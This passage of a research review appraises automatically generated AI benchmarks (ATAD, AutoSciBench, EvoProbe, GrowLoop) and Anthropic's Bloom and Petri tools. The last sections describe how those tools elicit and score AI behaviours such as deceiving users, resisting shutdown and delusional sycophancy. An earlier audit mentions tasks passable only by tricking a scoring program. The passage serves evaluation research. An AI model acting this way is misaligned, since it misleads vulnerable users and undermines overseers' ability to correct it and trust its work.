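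The student then tries to solve the approved item. If it fails, the item enters the benchmark. If it succeeds, the orchestrator reads the student's explanation and suggests how to make the item harder. The teacher writes a new version, and the orchestrator now also checks that the difficulty suits the intended level ("hard", "extreme" or "impossible"). If the new version fails the check, the teacher may make it slightly easier. AutoSciBench and EvoProbe, in the next section, use fuller records of how a model worked than the student's explanation.

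The loop stops when the student fails, when it reaches the maximum number of rounds, or when the teacher repeatedly fails to produce a valid harder version. In the last case, the benchmark keeps the previous valid version, which the student has usually solved. All the target models then answer the same finished set. ATAD therefore adapts to one student while the benchmark is being written, whereas MACEval adapts to each target model separately.

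Yoa and colleagues print most of the history of one item. The teacher first writes a five-sentence passage about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, in which the fourth sentence explains photosynthesis instead. The student picks it out as unrelated to the others. The orchestrator then has to identify what made this easy and suggest something subtler. The next version replaces the fourth sentence with one about how social conformity often influences group decisions, and adds a sixth sentence about dissonance. The anomaly now also comes from psychology, so the student has to recognize that it belongs to a different theory.

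The orchestrator's prompt for this second version lists sentence 4 as the correct answer and includes an instruction to be lenient and accept reasonable items with minor imperfections. Both make approval more likely. The orchestrator only needs to find the given answer plausible, whereas if it had to solve the item without seeing that answer, it might choose another sentence and so expose an ambiguity.

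In another case, the orchestrator did reject an item, because all five sentences were true and on topic and the passage had no clear anomaly. After feedback, the teacher wrote a passage on existentialism that claims Albert Camus based his idea of the absurd on quantum mechanics. The new item has a clear answer, but the reader needs to know something about Camus to find it, and the false sentence mostly stays on topic. The revision therefore moved the item away from testing coherence and towards testing knowledge.

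### Results with four sets of items

Yoa and colleagues built four sets of 700 items, 100 for each task. In each set, one model played all three roles. Twelve models, the newest of them OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, then answered both the first versions of the items and the final ones:

| Teacher, orchestrator and student | Mean accuracy, first versions | Mean accuracy, final versions | That model's own final score | Best final score |
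|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 60.9% | 72.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% | 39.2% | 44.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 47.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 52.3% | 63.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.3% | 45.5% | 51.4% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 57.7% |

Every model scored lower on the final versions of every set. Yoa and colleagues report an average drop of 37.3 percentage points, but the accuracies they report give about 28 points. They may have calculated a relative drop, which would be about 36%.

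GPT-4o scored a surprising 72% on its own set. If it had failed every item before the item entered the benchmark, it should have got most of them wrong again. Either many items entered after GPT-4o had solved them, because the loop ran out of rounds or valid harder versions, or many of its failures did not repeat. The paper does not report how often the loop ended for each reason, so it is hard to call the set a collection of the student's failures.

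A separate analysis covers only items that went through all four levels. With GPT-4o in every role, the average accuracy of the target models was 83.9% on the easy versions, 83.3% on the hard ones, 80.7% on the extreme ones and 70.9% on the "impossible" ones. The largest drop comes at the last step, and part of it could arise even if the questions got no harder. An item reaches the last level only if the student has solved the three earlier versions, so only the last version can be one the student failed. Other models tend to fail on some of the same items as the student, so this selection could raise their accuracy on the earlier versions too.

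Yoa and colleagues also used o3-mini and o4-mini as stand-ins for future models. The two models scored 72.1% and 72.4% on GPT-4o's set, no better than GPT-4o itself, and they take this as a sign that the test will remain useful as models improve. But six models from four companies scored between 71.9% and 72.9% on that set, and Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 0.99 for the twelve models in the main experiment. The test therefore could not separate the leading models even when it was new.

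About 40% of GPT-4o's errors on its own set came from the paragraph-order task, a true/false question. Random guessing would get 50% on this task, but eleven of the twelve models averaged between 11% and 32% across the four sets. On Gemini's set, GPT-3.5 Turbo got one answer in 100 right. The models must therefore have disagreed systematically with the answer key, either because the items misled them all in the same way or because many of the key's answers were wrong. For example, if the teacher swaps two sentences and the paragraph still reads well, a model that calls it coherent is right but is marked wrong.

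Some other low scores may come from inconsistent sentence numbering. In the printed item, the teacher's answer key numbers the sentences from zero, but the orchestrator's prompt numbers them from one. A target model that used the wrong numbering would lose the point even if it found the anomaly. This might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 5% on the bridge task, where guessing would give 20%, but it can't be confirmed from the paper.

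With Gemini 2.0 Flash in all three roles, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy changed little as the number of items per task rose from 50 to 1,000. Some of this stability was inevitable because each larger set included the smaller ones. Accuracy would also stay stable if the teacher kept repeating the same fault.

### Who decides that an item is valid

People chose ATAD's tasks and topics and wrote its prompts, but only models judged whether the finished items were valid. Yoa and colleagues compared GPT-4o's set with another that GPT-4o had made without an orchestrator, and asked four models to review both:

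| Reviewer | Items approved, no orchestrator | Items approved, with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 88.3% |

Without the orchestrator, the four models scored 4 to 8 points lower. Yoa and colleagues conclude that the unchecked items were harder only because more of them were flawed. This is probably partly true, since reviewers from three other companies also preferred the checked set.

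The number of remaining faults is less clear. GPT-4o, which had been the orchestrator, rejected 13% of the finished items when it reviewed them again. GPT-4o approved only 38% of the unchecked items, while Gemini approved 99%, so Gemini either was very lenient or had very different standards. Gemini was also the only checker for its own set, on which the target models scored lowest. Those items may be hard, or Gemini may have let more broken ones through.

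The main weakness is that the teacher and the orchestrator can misread an item in the same way. Suppose the teacher marks sentence 4 as the anomaly, but a careful reader would choose sentence 2. If the orchestrator finds sentence 4 plausible, the item passes. A student that chooses sentence 2 is then marked wrong, which ends the loop and adds the faulty item to the benchmark. Adding more models of the same kind may not help. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), all 14 model validators missed the same 26% of the invalid labels.

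Keeping only the items the student fails makes this worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 approved items have a wrong answer key. If the student is marked wrong on 45 of these and on 95 of the 950 sound items, the benchmark receives 140 items, and 32% of them are faulty, even though the orchestrator was right about 95% of the items it approved. The actual rates in ATAD are unknown. A check by Wang and colleagues is more encouraging, since only five of the 115 rewritten items they examined were faulty, and ChatGPT had failed them all. But those were mostly questions with definite answers, and the researchers were checking their own work.

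Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared newer checkers with people. They used 348 pairs of English sentences, with a label showing which sentence in each pair was supposed to sound acceptable. About 20 people had judged each pair. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the majority of people on 94 to 95% of pairs. But they caught only 9 to 20% of the pairs whose label people did not support, while a single person caught 47%. When the models saw the intended label, as ATAD's orchestrator does, they caught 28 to 40% but also rejected more good pairs, and overall they did no better than one person. These rates are rough because the English set had only 19 unsupported labels. In Quebec French, which had 112, the models caught 38 to 46% and a single person caught 50%.

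The same experiment suggests another reason why ATAD's orchestrator raised the scores. Tang and Qu found that language models scored 18.9 points lower, across English and French combined, on the valid pairs that their main model filter rejected than on the valid pairs it accepted. A checker may therefore discard valid items because they are difficult for models. ATAD's gain of 4 to 8 points could come from removing bad items, removing good but hard ones, or both, and a comparison without human reviewers cannot show which.

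The evidence on model checkers is more encouraging in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), where OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 GSM8K questions and 98% of its reports of invalid questions were correct. But that figure does not measure how many faults o1 missed, and 93% of the faults in the sample concerned automatic grading. Only about 7% were ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, which are the main danger in ATAD.

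More elaborate checks also leave errors. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used models to insert flaws into descriptions of machine-learning experiments, then ran several rounds of automatic checks, some of them by majority vote. Graduate students and PhDs reviewed a sample, and the paper estimates from their reviews that 86% of the items were valid. ATAD has no such estimate, so its evidence does not establish how many of its items are valid. It would help a lot to have people solve a few hundred items without the answer key, if the sample included many that the student had failed.

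### What one student does to the ranking

An item that the student gets wrong enters the benchmark, while one that it solves usually gets harder. This should penalise the student and any models that make the same mistakes. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this effect in older tests, where people or programs had selected items against a particular model and that model's score fell most. With automatic selection, the ranking could also depend heavily on which model was used to select the items, and the method picked too many items on which human annotators disagreed.

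A test may have the opposite effect and favour models related to the one that wrote it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write and grade translation tests, and each ranked itself first. When a separate quality metric did the grading, the advantage was smaller, but on average each model still ranked higher on its own texts than on the others'. In ATAD's main experiment, the same model was teacher and student, so the two effects could cancel out, and a small difference would not prove that either was absent.

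Yoa and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the mean accuracy of all other models from that of the models in the generator's family:

bias index = mean accuracy of the same family − mean accuracy of the other families

They report values close to zero and conclude that ATAD gives no family an advantage. Their accuracy tables lead to quite different values. The index also mixes bias with ability, because a strong family will have a positive index on any fair test. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the family's average lead on the other three sets:

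| Family that made the set | Reported index | Index from the accuracy tables | Lead on own set minus lead on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.5 | +13.9 | +6.4 |
| Gemini | −0.2 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Claude | +2.0 | −9.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama | −0.6 | +4.3 | +7.3 |

GPT and Llama models did relatively better on their own family's items, and Gemini and Claude models did relatively worse. With only two to four models per family, some with suspiciously low scores, these figures cannot establish a bias in either direction, but they do rule out the reported finding that all four indices are near zero. Yoa and colleagues also correctly point out that no generator's family had the top score on its own set, but a model can gain several points from a biased test without coming first.

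A mixed team gives a better view of the student's part. In one further run, Claude Sonnet 4 was the teacher, GPT-4o the orchestrator and Gemini 2.0 Flash the student. Yoa and colleagues compared the scores of seven models with their averages over the four original sets:

| Target model | Average with one model in all roles | Score with the mixed team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (student) | 58.9% | 54.6% | −4.4 |
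| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 57.4% | 56.4% | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o (orchestrator) | 56.0% | 57.6% | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.0% | 53.9% | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.2% | 51.7% | −2.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.5% | 52.6% | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.5% | 19.6% | +0.1 |

Yoa and colleagues describe the order as broadly preserved, but the student lost the most points and fell from first place to third, while the orchestrator gained the most and rose from third to first. One would expect this if the loop selects items that the student fails and the orchestrator understands. However, this is a single run in which all three roles changed at once, and differences of a few points can arise by chance. Separating the effects would require changing one role at a time and selecting items against several students from different model families.

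## AutoSciBench and EvoProbe: tests rewritten after models attempt them

Two systems from October 2026 give the models that revise a test much more information than the student's explanation in ATAD. Both systems test agents, which are models that can run code, open files and use other tools. Each system logs everything an agent does on a task, and this log is called a trajectory. Models then search the trajectories for shortcuts and mistakes and use what they find to write new tasks. AutoSciBench, which covers data analysis in science, reworks each task before adding it to the test. EvoProbe, which covers computer security, runs a whole round of testing and then writes a new set of tasks.

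### How AutoSciBench builds and revises a task

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) plans every task at two levels, a concept and a recipe. The concept sets out what the task should test: a scientific domain, a type of data, and the operations the solver has to perform, such as estimating or comparing. The recipe covers which data to find or simulate, what the question will reveal, what the solver must discover in the files, and how to compute and check the reference answer. To come up with concepts, the generator studies 100 questions from an existing human-made benchmark and the methods in recent scientific papers. Kim and colleagues did this for computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging.

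One biology task involves counting molecules. Before laboratories copy and sequence genetic material, they can attach a short random sequence, or barcode, to each molecule. All copies of a molecule then carry the same barcode, so the number of different barcodes shows how many molecules there were at the start. The concept is roughly "sequencing, a list of barcodes, estimating the number of original molecules". The generator follows the recipe to create the data files, compute the reference answer and write a question that specifies the files and the answer format but not the method.

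A solver then attempts the task three times without seeing the reference answer, and only an exact match counts as correct. Next, a judge reads the three trajectories, mainly to check whether the task is verifiable, meaning that the question and files lead to a single answer. It also rates the task as easy if all three attempts succeed, moderate if some do and hard if none do. The generator revises the task until it is both verifiable and hard, for up to ten rounds.

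In the first version of the barcode task, the barcodes contained no errors, so counting the different sequences gave the right answer. The generator then changed some letters to imitate real sequencing errors. Suppose ACGTAC appears 60 times and ACGTAT once. The second is probably a faulty copy of the first, so the two should count as one molecule. The solver now has to compare the sequences and how often each appears. In all three attempts, the solver counted every different sequence as a separate molecule and got the total wrong.

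This revision changed the recipe but kept the concept. If four recipe revisions in a row fail to produce a hard, verifiable task, the generator changes the concept as well. At the end, a model writes an experience card summarizing what worked, what to avoid, and how to choose and write future concepts. The card leaves out the task's data and answer so its lessons can carry over to other subjects. For example, a task on the electrical properties of a semiconductor junction informed a later one on how a thin film absorbs light. In both, the solver must first work out from the data which physical model applies. The solver sometimes solved the earlier task but always failed the later one.

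Kim and colleagues tested the cards in materials science. With the cards, the solver succeeded in 35.0% of attempts, down from 66.7% without them, and half of the tasks were hard, up from 15%.

Three failures are weak evidence that a task is hard. A solver with a 50% chance of success fails three times out of three one time in eight. If the generator wrote ten versions that were all this difficult, at least one would count as hard 74% of the time. Luck cannot explain the whole trend, because most first versions were easy, but some "hard" tasks will turn out to be easier on another try. In the finished materials test, the same solver got 62.0% right, compared with 35.0% in the experiment with cards, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same tasks.

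### How much harder the new tests were

Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 build 50 tasks in each field and GPT-5.6 Sol build another 50. Each model filled all the roles for its own tasks, including solver and judge. Ten models then took the finished tests. The table shows their average accuracy, with the change from the human-made test in brackets:

| Field | Human-made test | Test by Opus 4.8 | Test by GPT-5.6 Sol |
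|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% (−22.4) | 74.1% (−5.7) |
| Materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% (−25.5) | 77.6% (−18.1) |
| Clinical imaging | No comparable score | 71.1% | 74.5% |

The paper's headline falls of 22.4 and 25.5 percentage points therefore apply only to Opus 4.8's tests. The paper gives no comparison for clinical imaging because the human-made test has open-ended answers, which a model has to grade.

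The biology comparison is flawed because the scores on the human-made test come from its public leaderboard, where six of the ten models ran at a different or unreported reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before answering). But the other four models, which ran at the same effort, still fell by an average of 25.2 points on Opus 4.8's test and 5.7 on GPT-5.6 Sol's, so differences in reasoning effort do not explain the falls.

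Opus 4.8 did particularly badly on its own tests, as expected, because its failures had shaped them. It lost 39.7 points in biology and 34.0 in materials science. Without Opus 4.8, scores still fell by an average of 20.5 and 24.6 points, so most of the difficulty carries over to other models. The new materials test also separated the models much better. All ten scored between 92.7% and 97.7% on the human-made version and between 21.3% and 90.0% on Opus 4.8's.

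Newer models soon scored much higher. GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol's three tests, 15.1 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves little room for the next model to improve. Kim and colleagues suggest running the loop again with newer agents. A large laboratory could afford this, since each task cost between $22 and $114 to build, or about $1,100 to $5,700 for a test of 50.

Kim and colleagues also report that the new tests are of higher quality than the human-made ones, but the only raters were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that had written the new tasks. They scored each task from 1 to 5 on verifiability, usefulness to science, and fitness for testing agents. In biology, for instance, the average was 3.18 for the human-made test, 3.93 for Opus 4.8's and 4.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Opus 4.8 rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tests above its own in all three fields, so the raters did not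 simply prefer their own work.

In materials science, verifiability fell from 4.76 to 3.49 for Opus 4.8's tasks and 3.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol's, which the averages do not show. The overall score rose only because the human-made tasks had very low marks for usefulness and fitness. High marks for fitness are also partly expected, because the criterion rewards the planning and tool use that AutoSciBench is designed to require. The most important limitation is that the raters did not see the reference answers, so their scores are weak evidence of whether those answers are correct.

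A task can also be verifiable and still test the wrong thing. One of Opus 4.8's clinical tasks includes a chest X-ray and asks for the width of the heart relative to the chest. The question restricts the solver to the coordinates in a separate file, so the solver can get full marks without looking at the X-ray.

### EvoProbe's two rounds

*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts with 17 security exercises from an existing benchmark, Cybench. In each exercise the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, so a program can check whether it succeeded. The generator uses these examples to write new tasks in six categories. Each task includes the software environment, a scoring program and a reference solution. It is divided into four to six subtasks worth ten points in total, so an agent that completes only some of them earns partial credit.

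Every candidate task goes through three checks:

1. A program starts the environment and runs the reference solution, which has to receive full marks.
2. An older model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, attempts the task. If it gets full marks, the task is too easy and drops out.
3. Agents look for inconsistencies, leaked answers and unintended shortcuts. People verify what the agents report, and people make the final decision on whether to keep the task.

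Eight models took the tests, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.7 Plus. All eight also wrote tasks for the first round and judged both rounds. Each model attempts every task three times, and its average number of points is called the outcome. The judges then read one of the three attempts, choosing a successful one if there is one. They award up to 20 points for each of five qualities, such as sound reasoning and recovery from errors, and must cite specific actions as evidence. If the attempt failed, they also name the main cause. In the first round, the most common causes were a wrong hypothesis (27% of failures) and too little exploration (24%).

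GPT-5.6 Terra, the best performer in the first round, turns the judges' reports into lists of successful strategies and typical mistakes. These lists, together with statistics on where agents got stuck, form the feedback for the next round. In one category, for example, agents had often made untested assumptions about how a service worked. A new task in that category then required the agent to infer a rule from samples before continuing.

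### Weighting judges by how well they solve the task

EvoProbe gives more weight to judges that did well on the same task themselves. It uses a method named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who wrote about voting in the 18th century. With N judges, the judge that ranks R-th as a solver of the task gets

b = N − R + 1

weight = b / (sum of b over all judges)

Suppose three judges scored 8, 5 and 2 points on a task. Their b values are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If they give another agent's attempt 80, 70 and 40 points, the combined score is 80/2 + 70/3 + 40/6 = 70. A simple average would be 63.3.

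The idea is plausible, since a model that has solved a task should be better at recognising a good approach to it. But the weights depend only on how the judges rank by score, so scores of 8, 7.9 and 0 would produce the same weights as 8, 5 and 2. Judges with equal scores get equal weights, so on tasks where every judge scores zero, the method falls back on a simple average. It therefore cannot help on those tasks, where a competent judge would be most valuable.

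The best solver also has the most weight when it judges its own attempt. With eight judges and no ties, its weight is 8/36, or 22%. Any self-preference, one of the judge errors that later audits measure, would therefore affect the weighted score. Guo and colleagues do not compare the weighted scores with a simple average or with human ratings, so it is unclear whether the weighting helps. The weighting does not affect the outcome, which comes from the scoring programs.

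### The fall in round two

The generators wrote 169 candidate tasks over the two rounds, and 66 entered the tests. Guo and colleagues kept exactly one task per category from each generator in each round, so 66 out of 169 is not a pass rate. Round one had eight generators and six categories, which gave 48 tasks. Round two added 18 tasks from only three generators, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5, whose first tasks had been the hardest for the other models.

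Guo and colleagues compared the 18 new tasks with the 18 that the same three generators had written in round one. The eight models' mean outcome score fell from 4.07 to 3.59 out of ten, a relative fall of 11.8%. All eight scored lower, though GPT-5.5 lost only 0.04 points. The share of cases in which a model solved a task in all three attempts fell by 40%, from 10.42% to 6.25%, but this was a drop of only six cases, from 15 to nine out of 144.

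The eight falls are not independent evidence, because all the models took the same 18 tasks, and two or three unusually hard ones could have lowered every score. Guo and colleagues also did not have the generators write a second set without feedback, which would have shown how much scores vary from one set to the next. On the other hand, they had picked the generators whose first tasks were hardest, and some of that difficulty was probably luck, so without feedback the next tasks would probably have been slightly easier. The result is encouraging, but a single comparison of 18 tasks with 18 others cannot establish that the feedback caused the fall. Scores from the two rounds can be compared without a common scale only because the same models took both sets.

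### Why selecting for failure also selects broken tasks

Both systems favour tasks that models fail. A model gets the same score whether it fails because the task is hard or because the reference answer is wrong, the question leaves out necessary information or the software does not work.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 tasks are broken, and the solver fails all of these and 20% of the sound ones. About a fifth of the tasks it fails are then broken, but this share changes a lot with the strength of the solver and with how many broken tasks a checker removes first:

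| Situation | Sound tasks kept | Broken tasks kept | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver fails 20% of sound tasks, no checker | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| Stronger solver fails 5% of sound tasks, no checker | 48 | 50 | 51% |
| Solver fails 20%, checker catches a third of broken tasks | 190 | 33 | 15% |
| Solver fails 20%, checker catches five-sixths of broken tasks | 190 | 8 | 4% |

The second row is the most worrying for a test that is supposed to keep up with progress. Better models solve more of the sound tasks but still fail the broken ones, so broken tasks make up a growing share of the tasks models fail, even if the generator makes no more mistakes than before.

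Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study by a different Guo from EvoProbe's, measured the effect in image recognition. The broken share after selection is

θ = πc / f

where π is the broken share before selection, c is the share of broken items that survive it, and f is the share of all items that survive. In the first row of the table, this gives 0.05 × 1 / 0.24 = 0.21. For real data, Guo used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, which people had labelled again from scratch. In this new labelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that one particular classifier got wrong, the figure was 28%. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, it was 61%.

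Audits of other benchmarks show the same problem. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined command-line tasks, including 125 that no agent had honestly solved. In 14 of these the reference solution itself failed, in eight most failures came from technical problems with the environment, and four could be passed only by tricking the scoring program. Together these 26 tasks make up 21% of the 125. Another 21 lacked evidence that they could be solved. The remaining 78 passed the checks, but only 25 of those had a reference solution that had worked at least twice. *MMGist* (2026), a study of benchmarks that combine text and images, found 695 of 23,250 questions that none of the 12 models answered correctly. Manual checks found faults in 27.8% of the 695.

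An initial rate of 5% may be optimistic, too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an agent to inspect 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than 25.7% of the tasks. Some of these problems let bad work pass, so selecting tasks that models fail would not retain all of the flawed tasks.

A good checker can prevent much of the damage, but the share of faults that model checkers catch varies widely between studies. Tang and Qu's models caught 28 to 40% of the unsupported labels when they could see the intended answer, which is close to the rate in the third row of the table. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor matched 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified in 50 bioinformatics tasks, which is the rate in the last row. The audit cost less than $15, so there is little reason to skip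 it.

### Testing the safeguards

AutoSciBench's main safeguard is the judge, which must find a task verifiable before the task can count as hard. The judge has the solver's full trajectories, but it is the same model that wrote the task and failed to solve it, so it may repeat its own misunderstanding. It is also instructed to treat answers reached by shortcuts as the solver's mistakes, not as signs of ambiguity. This is reasonable when the solver was careless, but it could lead the judge to dismiss a valid alternative.

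The barcode task shows how difficult the decision can be. The generator simulated the data, so its reference answer is the true number of molecules. But a rare barcode that differs from a common one by a single letter could be a copying error or a real molecule. If the data fit both explanations, no solver can work out the true number. Kim and colleagues report no review by human experts that could have caught such cases.

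The scores of newer models give some independent evidence of how many tasks are broken. Because answers must match exactly, a model will rarely get a broken task right, so the best model's error rate is a rough upper limit on the share of broken tasks. On GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, this limit is 4% in biology, 4% in materials science and 10% in clinical imaging. On Opus 4.8's tests, it is 19%, 10% and 17%. The true shares are probably lower, since models also fail sound tasks, but the limit can be too low if a newer model makes the same mistake as the generator or guesses the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests therefore seem mostly sound. Opus 4.8's tests are harder, but some of the extra difficulty could come from broken tasks.

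EvoProbe's safeguards are stronger, mainly because people take part in the review. The reviewers don't accept a working reference solution as sufficient proof that an agent can solve the task, because the solution's author knows things that an agent cannot see. When a trial run fails, review agents check whether the agent could have found the information it needed and whether the service worked properly. They attribute the failure to either a defect in the environment or a lack of ability, and people check their findings. EvoProbe's filter is also mild, since it removes only the tasks that one older model solves completely. In the ImageNet data, selecting images that a single classifier got wrong did much less damage than selecting images that all 66 got wrong.

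There is some evidence that human review can undo the effect of selection. ImageNet-A is a test built from photos that a classifier got wrong, from which people then picked out the clear images. In Guo's audit, 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The audit relied on one annotator, who could not decide on 60 of the 200 images.

Guo and colleagues do not report how many candidate tasks for EvoProbe the reviewers rejected as broken, or how many faults remained. Successful attempts offer a partial check, because they show that a task can be solved. In round one, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 39 of the 48 tasks at least once. GPT-5.5 did best on this measure in round two, solving seven of 18. Other models may have solved some of the remaining 11, but there is less evidence that the harder tasks work.

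Checking the tasks that models fail would take time, but it would not necessarily make a test easy. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. Their average accuracy was 22% on the full set and 44% on the 444 images that two separate relabellings had confirmed were correctly labelled and showed only one kind of object. The verified images were still difficult, but much less so than the full set.

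### GrowLoop: changing the grading rules as well

*GrowLoop*, a system from Alibaba (Lin, Gao and colleagues, May 2026), tests how human-like a model is in conversation, a quality with no reference answer to check. Both the test conversations and the rubric (the list of grading criteria) can change.

The process starts with 50 conversations and four replies to each. Three human experts agreed on the rating of each reply. Models derive a rubric from these ratings, have a judge apply it, and revise it where the judge disagrees with the experts. In one conversation, the user kept rejecting the model's attempts to talk, and the model said it would stop and keep the user company quietly. The experts rated this reply acceptable, but the judge gave it the top mark because the rubric's criterion was relevance to the topic. Under the revised rubric, the judge checks whether the user wanted the reply.

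GrowLoop then generates 500 new conversations. If the strongest model does too well on part of the rubric, GrowLoop writes harder cases for that part. If replies have a fault that the rubric does not cover, people must again label new examples before the rubric gets a new criterion. On 178 of the generated conversations, all three experts agreed on only 51.1% of the replies. When the judge compared pairs of these replies, it matched the experts' preference, including ties, 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the best of nine other methods.

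GrowLoop also checks for broken cases by requiring the best of four models to average between 60 and 75 points out of 100. Lin and colleagues regard a higher average as a sign of saturation and a lower one as a sign of broken cases. The finished set passed with 69.5, but the average doesn't identify which cases are faulty, and many easy cases could keep it in range despite quite a few broken ones.

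Another rule requires the cases to rank the four models largely in an order that Lin and colleagues fixed beforehand from other benchmarks, so the finished test's agreement with that order is not independent evidence that it ranks models correctly. If a new criterion later showed that a supposedly weaker model is better at conversation, the rule would also make GrowLoop discard the cases that show it. Lin and colleagues have tested only one full cycle, which is not enough to tell whether this happens.

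## Bloom and Petri: automated tests of how a model behaves

Bloom and Petri, two open-source tools from Anthropic, test what a model tends to do, for example whether it deceives users or resists a shutdown. They start from a few sentences in which a researcher describes a behaviour or a situation, whereas GrowLoop, which had no reference answers, could start from replies that experts had rated.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, shows why such tests need a different design. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on the context. "You're right" is a good answer when the user is right, but not when the user plans to stop taking a necessary medicine. A model may also become sycophantic only after the user has insisted several times. A test therefore needs many situations in which a sycophantic model and an honest one would act differently, and a grader that reads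 the whole conversation. Bloom and Petri use models both to create the situations and to grade the conversations.

### One behaviour through Bloom's four stages

Bloom's stages are understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tests models for delusional sycophancy, among other behaviours. A model is delusionally sycophantic when it endorses and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality or offering suitable guidance. For example, it might encourage a user who believes they have a telepathic link with a pet.

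Before the run, the researcher writes a configuration file, called a seed, which contains a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and settings such as which models to use. For delusional sycophancy, the seed included two real cases of health-related sycophancy and set the conversation length to five turns, each with one user message and one reply.

In the understanding stage, an agent reads the seed and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour comes about, why it matters and what happens in the examples. Later stages reuse this account, which keeps their agents on topic and makes them less likely to refuse the work as unsafe.

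The ideation agent then writes the scenarios. A scenario about the pet owner would describe her and her situation, outline the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and sketch how the model might come to agree with her.

In the rollout stage, an agent plays the pet owner and writes each message after reading the target's last reply. If the target suggests that the owner is reading her dog's body language, she might answer that the dog told her about a neighbour's illness before anyone knew. When the target is supposed to use tools, the agent also makes up the tools' output. The conversation ends when it reaches the maximum length or the agent has elicited the behaviour.

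Finally, a judge reads the transcript and rates how strongly the behaviour is present on a scale from 1 to 10. It can also score other qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was. Bloom does not test a scenario before the target sees it, so these extra scores are the main way to filter out bad scenarios afterwards.

The headline result is the elicitation rate:

elicitation rate = (rollouts with a score of 7 or more) / (all rollouts)

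If 30 of 100 conversations score at least 7, the elicitation rate is 30%. The cut-off makes this rate sensitive to how strict the judge is. Suppose 20 of those 30 conversations scored exactly 7. A second judge that scores every conversation one point lower would rank them in the same order, so the two judges' scores would have a Spearman correlation of 1, but the second judge's elicitation rate would be 10%.

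A meta-judge then reads the scores and summaries for the whole suite, which is the set of rollouts from one run. It reports which scenarios and strategies brought out the behaviour and how varied the suite was. To test it, Gupta and colleagues generated six suites of 50 delusional-sycophancy conversations at different diversity settings. The meta-judge was not given the settings, but its diversity ratings matched them well. At a setting of 0.2, the 50 conversations come from ten scenarios and four variations of each, so a rate measured on them is less informative than one measured on 50 separate scenarios.

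### How Petri explores

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for many kinds of behaviour at once. A Petri seed is a short instruction for a single situation, whereas a Bloom seed configures a whole suite. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation of the current version, lists more than 170 built-in seeds, including one about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. From a one-paragraph seed, Petri's generator, called the auditor, invents the user, writes the system prompt and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy or "admirable" behaviour, and cites the messages that support each score.

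The auditor can also rewind the conversation. If the target tells the manic user to see a doctor, the auditor can return to an earlier point, rephrase the user's message and continue from there. This makes it easier to find a weakness, but eliciting a behaviour after several attempts does not measure how often it occurs. If each attempt has a 10% chance of eliciting a behaviour, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

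Bloom does not rewind, because its purpose is to measure how common a behaviour is. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure it. Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models that went through the same seeds. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could plausibly elicit each behaviour.

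For that version, Anthropic ran every target on 181 seeds with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had three judges from different companies score each of the 362 transcripts per target. Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's habits on the result. Bloom's published tests used a single model, Claude Opus 4.1, as both generator and judge.

### Results on four behaviours

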